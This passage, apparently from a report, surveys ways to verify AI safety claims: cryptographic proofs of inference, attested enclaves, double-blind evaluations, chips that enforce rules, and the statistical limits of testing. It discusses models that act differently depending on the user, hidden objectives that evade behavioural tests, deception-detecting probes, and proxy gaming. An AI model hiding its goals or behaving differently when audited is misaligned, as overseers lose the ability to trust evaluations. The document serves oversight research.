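Many published claims about how much computation these proofs need are out of date. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, but newer systems can prove a whole reply at once. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. By November, one graphics processor could produce such a proof in a minute and a half.

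The table converts the reported times to a common speed. The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so only the large differences mean much. (A mebibyte, or MiB, is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | Proof size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Xia and colleagues |
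| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB | Solberg |

Sable took 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Across the models Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company behind Sable, but the company has released the code and the scripts for every measurement.

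FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and Solberg describes it as a rival to his own system. It hides the weights and handles a far larger model, although that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. FlashProve's speed figure counts every token in a passage of 1,024, but by default the proof certifies only the one token that follows the passage. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve also does not check the random choices a model makes between likely words, or whether the developer cut a reply short. Sable checks both. It derives the random choices from a number the customer supplies, so the developer cannot rerun the model until it gets an answer it prefers.

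Without such hardware and tuning, proofs are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, took an average of 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

Cryptographic proofs about AI systems are hard to produce partly because AI chips are built for quick, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The developer must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

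These costs are now low enough for an occasional test. If each of the roughly 3,000 cases in the hospital's test took 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove the whole test in a little over three days on one processor, for about $190. These figures are for a medium-sized open model. The $190 is a very small part of the cost of bringing a medical product to market.

A service that runs on 10,000 processors would need at least 410,000 more to prove every answer at Sable's ratio. Long inputs make this worse, because the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. Attention already makes up about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens, and a long medical record or a day's work by an AI agent can be many times longer. None of the systems in the table has proved the answers of a leading closed model at the lengths its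 customers use. Proof is therefore feasible for occasional tests of some large models, but not yet for everything a frontier model produces.

### Proving a sample of the answers

Sampling reduces the computation needed for proofs. The developer commits to every answer as it gives it, and an auditor later picks a few at random and demands proofs of those. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called IMMACULATE that works this way and links all the requests in a chain of hashes. If the auditor picks one answer in a thousand, the proofs add only 5% to the developer's computing bill, even when proving an answer takes fifty times as much computation as producing it.

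Suppose the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. An auditor who checks 300 random answers has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the substitutions, whether the developer gave a hundred thousand answers or ten billion. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. A developer that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often, so sampling is a strong defence against this kind of cheating.

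Random sampling is a weak defence against rare changes. If the developer altered one answer in a million, the same 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding an altered answer. A developer could give a single customer a different model, or an intruder could tamper with a few prescriptions, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The sample also has to come from a complete record. It cannot include an answer that the developer left out of the chain, so customers need to keep receipts and compare them with the chain.

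Some checks require less computation than a full proof but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only a selected path through them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the customer sees the weights along the path and learns nothing directly about the calculations elsewhere. Protected hardware that signs a record of what it ran also requires less computation, but the customer has to trust the hardware's maker.

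### What a proof would tell the hospital

In the hospital example, a proof of the audit calculation could show that the developer ran the test on this model as described. The developer would commit to the model, receive the questions, and prove the answers and the final count. But if a pharmacist marked the answers, the proof would cover only the adding up of the marks.

A proof of inference shows that the answer it accompanies came from the model that was evaluated, and checking a random sample of answers would probably expose large-scale substitution. This would be a real gain, because certification alone doesn't prevent substitution. *Accountable Algorithms* reports that American election officials have often used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version.

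Proofs are much less useful for showing whether a test measures danger in real use. Volkswagen's engine software, which Scaramuzza and colleagues cite as a warning, detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and behaved differently on the road. A proof that the same software ran in both places would have been true but falsely reassuring. Choosing the test questions after the developer commits to the model makes it harder to train for the test, but someone still has to decide which questions represent the danger, and some of these judgements cannot be reduced to a calculation.

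Like a matching hash, a cryptographic proof cannot show that the version it covers is the only one in use. Someone also still has to act when a check fails.

Even a perfect proof of inference does not show that the model's answer is correct. Suppose the small network outputs a dose of 12 milligrams for a patient who needs 4. The weights match the commitment and every equation holds, so the hospital's computer accepts the proof. The patient gets three times the correct dose. Because of the proof, the developer cannot deny at the inquiry that its model recommended that dose.

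## What attested hardware adds and who must be trusted

Protected hardware can establish many of the same facts as a cryptographic proof, provided people trust the chip's maker, and it may add only a few per cent to the computation. The developer runs its model in a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran.

### Remote attestation, step by step

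Engineers call the protected part of the processor a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Remote attestation shows a distant party which code an enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure, which for a hospital would go as follows:

1. In the factory, the maker burns a secret number into the chip. The chip derives a private key from it, and the maker publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
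2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the hospital's number and a new public key that the enclave has just created.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the maker's certificate. It looks for its own number, which rules out an old report, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
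6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read them.

The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so a technician who examined it would see only scrambled data. But the measurement describes the software only as it was loaded, so an administrator who could log in remotely could change the program after the chip had signed the report. The software must therefore exclude remote logins and anything else that would let people alter it or send data out.

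The fifth step depends on where the expected value comes from. If the developer only gives the hospital a hash, a match shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but that program might copy every patient's record to the developer. Someone outside the company has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that hash. With ordinary software, this confirmation often fails because compiling the same source twice can give slightly different files. In a *reproducible build*, the same source always gives an identical file, so anyone can compile it and compare hashes. The hospital does not have to do this itself, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

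Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot rebuild the chip's lowest-level firmware and have to trust Intel or AMD for it. A model's weights have no source code that a person could read, and rebuilding them would mean repeating the training. Their hash is therefore informative only when people have tested that exact file.

### Safety tests inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions. The auditor then sends encrypted test questions and marking code to a fresh enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record tying the result to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later asks a question, another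 enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and shuts down if it has not. The customer receives a signed statement linking the model, its test result, the question and the answer.

For the hospital, this would cover three of the six statements behind the developer's claim: that the test ran as described, that it ran on this model, and that customers receive that same model. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a self-driving car's operator could use the record in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

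Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They compared it with a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), using three tests of 500 prompts each. The prototype scored 51.4% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. In the second test, it gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts, compared with 2.6% for the GPU version. Its summaries of news articles in the third test were somewhat worse.

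The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. At that speed, one machine would take about 77 days to process the hospital's 3,000 cases of 4,096 tokens each. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without the enclave. With the enclave, their prices come to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much.

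Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own enclaves. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes tests of protected processors with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the overhead on the company's H100 chip below 5%.

They used that chip for a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August as the first to keep both a developer's commercial model and an outside tester's questions secret. Normally, testing a company's model reveals the questions to the company, and they may end up in its training data. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.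 The 2026 pilot put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the enclave with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an American auditing institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

Google also wanted to keep parts of its code secret. The design allows this if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google found it too hard to rewrite all its code this way, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

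These concessions matter because Google was both the cloud operator in the pilot and the owner of the model under test, and AVERI wanted to keep Google from seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, say that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude. The pilot is good evidence that the method works with a willing developer, but weaker evidence that it would work with one that wants to cheat.

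### Apple's public log

Apple has the most developed system in public use. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run, it sends the request to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the requirements for these servers. They must use a person's data only to answer the request, delete the data afterwards and never show it to Apple's staff.

Apple records the hash of every software release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected. The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement matches an entry. Apple therefore cannot send one person's requests to special software without leaving a permanent public trace. It promises to publish each program within 90 days of logging it, so people may use flawed software for up to three months before outsiders can find the problem. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*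 lists rewards of up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. But Apple releases the source code of only some components, so researchers must study much of the system as compiled programs they cannot rebuild.

Google relied on an outside auditor's validation for the first release of its rival service, Private AI Compute, and promised further attestation later. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture and 64 on selected components. Such a review can find design errors that an automatic check would miss, but it describes only the system the reviewers saw, whereas Apple's phones check the server before each request.

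In June 2026 Apple extended its system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri, Apple's voice assistant, runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini. Attestation can evidently work at the scale of a consumer product. But Apple uses it to support a promise about privacy, and the log does not show whether Siri's answers are safe.

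### Tang's proposal for frontier models

Frontier models have no equivalent of Apple's log, as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, pointed out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026). Before releasing a model, a laboratory may publish a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and invite outside auditors to test it. Tang objects that no outsider can confirm that the audited model is the one the public is using, or that the record of the tests is complete. The model sold as "4.5" may change from one day to the next.

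Tang proposes three steps. The developer would publish a hash as part of each model's name and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let others replay a test. It would record complete transcripts of the safety tests inside an enclave. Finally, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit to a date or condition for revealing it, such as when public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. People could then check the hash and transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model produced particular answers.

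Customers who use a model over the internet cannot check the published hash themselves, so they would also need attestation of the model being served, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, or a proof with each answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so that people can trace them to specific weights. The escrow is harder to automate. Tang does not name anyone who would hold the file, or anyone who could make a developer open it if the developer changed its mind.

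### Chips that enforce rules

Engineers could also build chips that block certain work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design behind Ammann and Dalrymple's essay for the Institute for Progress. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a second processor, the guarantee processor. Both processors would be inside a sealed enclosure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

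Guarantee processors in many machines could combine their records into one signed claim, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. They could also stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but they could not recognise misuse that looks like ordinary work. Each device might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to set the device's rules.

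None of this exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI through its hardware:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Attestation that builds on commercial enclaves |
| Needs research | Guarantee processors, counting computation on the chip, attestation that withstands a hostile state |
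| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip firms had started in 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2031 and 2034.

Commercial enclaves differ from the research category mainly in who might attack them. Cloud companies use enclaves to reassure customers and usually have little to gain from breaking into one. A developer with its own data centre has physical access to the machines and may want to falsify a result. Researchers have used such access to defeat the protections of current enclaves.

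### Who holds the keys

A root of trust is the person, firm, key or device whose honesty a scheme takes for granted. The schemes above distribute this role differently:

| Scheme | Hardware maker | Controls software or rules | Runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audits prototype | Amazon | Amazon, for the firmware | Amazon |
| Double-blind pilot | Intel, NVIDIA | Google, for the operating system | Google |
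| Private Cloud Compute at Apple | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute at Google | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Apple | Google |
| Guarantee processor (proposed) | Makers of the chip and enclosure | From the owner to a group of states | The owner, whom the enclosure must resist |

A dishonest chip maker could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and reports signed with that key would pass the hospital's checks. Whoever holds the update key can later change what the device does. With guarantee processors, that person could stop every chip by withholding the next update. Ansari expects many states to reject an arrangement that gives anyone so much power over their computers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance.

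Every company named in the table is American, and the US government might pressure a chip maker, as it did Anthropic. An American hospital may not mind that risk, but a Chinese ministry checking an American training run would have good reason to doubt a certificate from NVIDIA.

### Can better designs remove the need for trust?

Defenders of these schemes have answers to much of this. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be fully open so that rival states can examine it. That would expose a flaw in the design, but the states would still need to know that the factory had followed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore also want the supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction, which means letting people into factories.

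Another answer is to use several roots of trust. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for components that could leak personal data. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware, but they note that this raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each of two makers has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If the hospital accepts a result only when both machines agree, faking one would require both to be compromised, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. But each machine holds a copy of the model and the questions, so the chance of a leak rises to about 2%. The gain in reliability also depends on the makers being independent, which one government with power over both could undermine.

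Better enclosures would make tampering harder. Ansari thinks tampering need not be impossible, provided it leaves evidence, as with the seals and inspections that monitor nuclear material. This seems a more attainable goal, but it requires inspectors with a right to enter the data centre.

Attested hardware changes who must be trusted, and the change can be worthwhile. A hospital that once relied on the developer's word would instead rely on a chip maker and a cloud company, neither of which normally gains from a flattering score on someone else's drug test. For that hospital, the first premise, proof, largely holds because the check is cheap and exposes few secrets. The premise is much weaker for a regulator investigating whoever owns the machines, or for a state that does not trust the chip maker's government.

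Apple still has people check the hardware that its cryptography depends on. It photographs its servers' components in high resolution before sealing the machines, and an outside observer monitors the later checks at the data centre. Apple also commissions an independent auditor, who reports every quarter on how the company prepares and protects the machines but gives no opinion on its AI services.

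## Safety claims that cannot be stated as a checkable fact

Developers can prove which model took a test, what it answered and how its score was calculated. The second premise, specification, also requires that people be able to state what matters about an AI system as facts that can be proved in the same way. "The model gave no dangerous answer to these 3,000 questions" is such a fact, but "the model is safe for patients" is not, so the premise depends on how well the first claim can substitute for the second.

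### What a proven test result covers

Suppose the hospital's developer proves that its model answered 3,000 test questions without a dangerous error. This supports a dangerous error rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n trials without an error.

Ruling out rarer errors takes many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at the same level of confidence it takes 299 clean trials to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, but 299,572 to rule out 1 in 100,000. She regards about 100,000 trials as the most a tester could manage, which is too few to rule out the rarest harms. At Sable's price, proving 300,000 answers would cost only about $19,000, but someone would also have to write 300,000 different questions and mark the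 answers.

The questions have to be different because the arithmetic assumes independent trials. A tester could take 120 clinical cases and vary the patient's name, age and weight to make 25 versions of each. That gives 3,000 questions, but the model will tend to get all versions of a case right or all of them wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between versions, Kaur's correction reduces the 3,000 questions to the equivalent of about 880 independent ones. The test then supports a limit of roughly 1 in 300.

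A clean result also does not show how many errors a system could make on questions unlike those in the test, such as questions about patients the tester left out. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test requests resemble real attacks.

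Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a particular model, that failure is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the 90% figure needs evidence, and Kaur recommends first trying the campaign on a model known to have the fault. A developer could prove that the transcript of a campaign is genuine and complete, but this would not show whether the expert was skilled.

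### Models that recognise the user

Test results may also depend on who the model thinks is asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a study of this effect, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers presented Claude with 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's name, occupation and email address, much as it might in a normal coding session. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

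The average effects were small. When the user was identified as a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in an ethical dilemma, and it scored other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often. The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users.

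Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, which gave testers a way to notice the problem. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

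Zhong and colleagues say the effects are not obviously harmful so far, and they did not test drug doses. Their study gives reason to doubt that an auditor and a nurse will always get the same answer to the same question, even from the same weights. An auditor can demand cryptographic proofs for a random sample of the answers nurses have already received, when nothing marked the questions as a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample models this way. Steinhardt objected that such sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen.

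### Hidden objectives

Claims that something is absent are harder still to test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that pursued another goal only outside tests would produce the same test results as a model without that goal. Seth and Sankarapu still consider behavioural tests adequate for many narrower claims, such as that a model has a particular ability or that its bias stays within a stated limit. They object that governments now also ask for evidence about hidden objectives and accept behavioural test results as if they provided it.

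How much the argument matters depends on how well a model would conceal a hidden objective. If concealment were perfect, a clean record would be equally likely with or without the hidden objective, so it would provide no evidence either way, however many proven tests it contained. If a model with a hidden objective gave itself away in one test per 1,000 on average, and a model without one never failed, 3,000 clean tests would cut the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of about 20. Clean tests are therefore useful evidence against a poorly concealed objective. But the tester has to guess how often a model would give itself away, and more capable models will probably do so less often.

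Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose running such checks in enclaves, so outsiders could confirm the result without copying the weights.

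Seth and Sankarapu's proposal would turn a vague claim about objectives into a number that hardware could attest. But the number might measure the wrong thing, because a probe can give the same reading every time without having found the part of the model that matters. They call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and respond by requiring three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. If the three disagree, or if a developer trains its model to satisfy all of them, someone has to interpret the results. They say they would change their minds if, for example, within two or three years evaluators were routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

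### When a check needs an outside answer

Some claims depend on an answer that a computer cannot work out from the files. Suppose an AI system reads a worker's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. She wants to keep her records private, but her employer wants to know whether the conclusion is sound, which depends on what a physician would say about the records. Cryptographers call the physician an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can write down as equations. A laboratory that measures whether a drug is toxic is another example.

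Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that the employer cannot always check such a conclusion without learning anything else about the records. No method works for every calculation that consults an oracle, even if the employer spends much longer on the check than the original calculation took.

Their proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, which they compare to drug testing. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and 0 means that the molecule passed. The smallest useful version has four molecules and two tests:

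| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

A company claims that some molecule passes every test. In this example the claim is true, and the molecule's name, 10, is a trade secret. Anyone who knows the name can check the claim by looking up two entries. In the full version, a name has m binary digits, so there are 2ᵐ rows and m columns. When m is 300, there are more rows than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could find an all-zero row by searching.

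Suppose the table has no all-zero row, which happens about 37% of the time in a large table. A cheat picks a row at random and follows the honest company's procedure as if every entry in that row were 0. It sends exactly the messages that an honest company would send if the row really were all zeros. A business partner checking the claim has to accept those messages from the honest company but reject them from the cheat. The two situations differ only in the entries of that row, so the partner has to look there. To look up the row, the partner must name it, and the name is the secret. Similarly, nobody can ask a laboratory to test a molecule without telling it which molecule to test.

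The theorem rules out only a method that works for every calculation of this kind. It does not apply to audits that are ordinary calculations on committed files, with no outside judgement. Chiesa and colleagues give ZkAudit and OATH as examples. The table is an extreme case because its entries are random and unrelated. Real medical and laboratory questions have more structure, so some particular checks may be possible in private. But no general-purpose system can privately verify every AI judgement, including those that rely heavily on human experts, unless something else changes.

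Chiesa and colleagues also found that it is enough for the physician to sign each answer together with the question. The AI system keeps the records and signed answers private, and gives the employer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds validly signed answers supporting the conclusion "fit to work at heights". The employer can check the proof without asking the physician anything. This works for every calculation that consults an oracle, and it relies only on a standard assumption about hash functions.

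The physician is now a root of trust. She sees the questions and can infer things about the worker from them. She must sign only genuine answers and keep her key safe. This may be a worthwhile trade-off, since employers already rely on medical certificates. But the proof is just as valid if the physician was careless, or if the company chose her because she approves everyone. People trust a physician's signature partly because a public authority can take away her licence.

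### Choosing what to prove

Even when every fact can be proven, people may disagree about which facts matter. Take a model that flags patients who are likely to misuse opioid painkillers, so that doctors prescribe them something else. It treats two groups of 1,000 patients as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would misuse the drug | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
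| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of misuse cases missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of other patients wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The model looks fair by the first two percentages, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of cases in each. But a patient who would never misuse the drug is four times as likely to be refused it in group A as in group B.

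Better engineering of the proof cannot remove this conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the quantities are tied together by a formula, in which p is the share of a group that would misuse the drug:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − share missed)

This gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If precision and the share of missed cases are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The developer could bring group A's rate down to 5% by cutting its wrong flags from 100 to 25. If the model still missed 20% of cases, 94% of the flags in group A would then be correct, compared with 80% in group B.

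A developer could prove any of these figures. It could also undergo the audit OATH was built for, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. The model leaves 50% of group A and 80% of group B unflagged, so it would probably fail. A doctor might want a flag to mean the same thing for every patient, while a patient in group A with a painful injury might care more about false alarms. The choice between these measures depends on how bad it is to refuse someone pain relief and how bad it is to supply an addiction.

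The definition of failure also affects less contentious measurements. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways. The narrowest definition counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Google's open model Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers, or about 141,000 failures per million queries under the second definition and none under the first. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, which counts as failure only under the third. A developer could therefore truthfully prove a low failure rate by choosing a narrower definition.

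How much evidence to demand is also a value judgement. Kaur derives the amount from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts with even odds that the model is safe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as delaying a safe model, would need at least 9,204 trials without harm to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. A regulator who considers it ten times as bad would need about half as many.

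Some safety claims depend on facts outside the computer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if someone uses an AI system to look for flaws in software, a guarantee processor cannot show whether that person means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The computation may be identical in either case. They suggest using inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work to supply the missing context.

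### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of formal proof respond by trying to put more of the outside world into the mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Omohundro, Tegmark and Ammann co-wrote the paper, and Omohundro's provable contracts are one version of the idea.

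In the drug pump example, a proof that the pump keeps to its paracetamol limit would not account for a patient who had taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol before coming to hospital. A guaranteed safe pump would have a world model that included other sources of the drug and how the patient's body clears it. The specification could then limit the risk of liver damage, which is what the hospital cares about.

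This approach addresses some of the objections to testing. A proof covers every case that the world model allows, rather than only a sample. The pump also rejects every dose that lacks a valid proof, so it matters much less whether the system has a hidden objective or recognises the nurse.

A safety claim is harder to specify when it depends on more of the world. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They acknowledge that a chatbot is harder, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. In their example of a medical diagnosis system, the specification calls for precise diagnoses and "precise and effective treatment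 recommendations", and the world model is "a model of the human body". Doctors would agree with that specification, but nobody can yet write it or the world model in a form that a proof checker could use.

Replacing an uncheckable safety claim with a measurable substitute can make a system less safe. A developer might define harmful advice as advice that is followed by a hospital admission. A system optimised to score well on that measure could do so by persuading sick people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

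Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a system stays safe for 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety in reality (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a toxicologist, for example, can read an assumption and object to it.

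### Cheaper proofs and the authority to choose

Formal proof used to be impractical for most purposes because it took years of expert labour, but this is changing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, which its agents had produced in 24 days.

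Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on guaranteed safe AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models would probably soon be able to do much of it. The programme moved the plan's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

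These mathematical results show that proving has become easier, but they are weaker evidence that specifying what to prove has. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody has a comparably precise statement of "this model does not give harmful medical advice".

Making proofs easier to produce should still improve specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates differ. Suppose a programmer limits the pump to 4 grams per calendar day instead of 4 grams in any 24 hours. An AI system could quickly find the case of a patient who receives 4 grams just before midnight and another 4 grams just after. Any pharmacist who saw this would correct the rule. Many specification errors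 are probably like this, in that everyone agrees on the correction once someone points out the problem.

The doctor and the patient in group A would still disagree about the painkiller model even if an AI system instantly calculated its false-positive rates for both groups. Easier proof can show people exactly what they would give up under each option, which may help them compromise, but it does not determine whose preference should prevail.

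Ammann, the current director of ARIA's programme, recognises this in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026. She writes that as AI takes over the work of proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She asks how the choice of acceptable risks can be legitimate to the people it affects, and wants research on public deliberation and on ways to combine conflicting preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that "collective deliberation" should ideally determine the specification. Neither document names a body that would make the final decision. Ammann also reports that an international agreement to run powerful AI only behind a verifier has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on applications such as cybersecurity.

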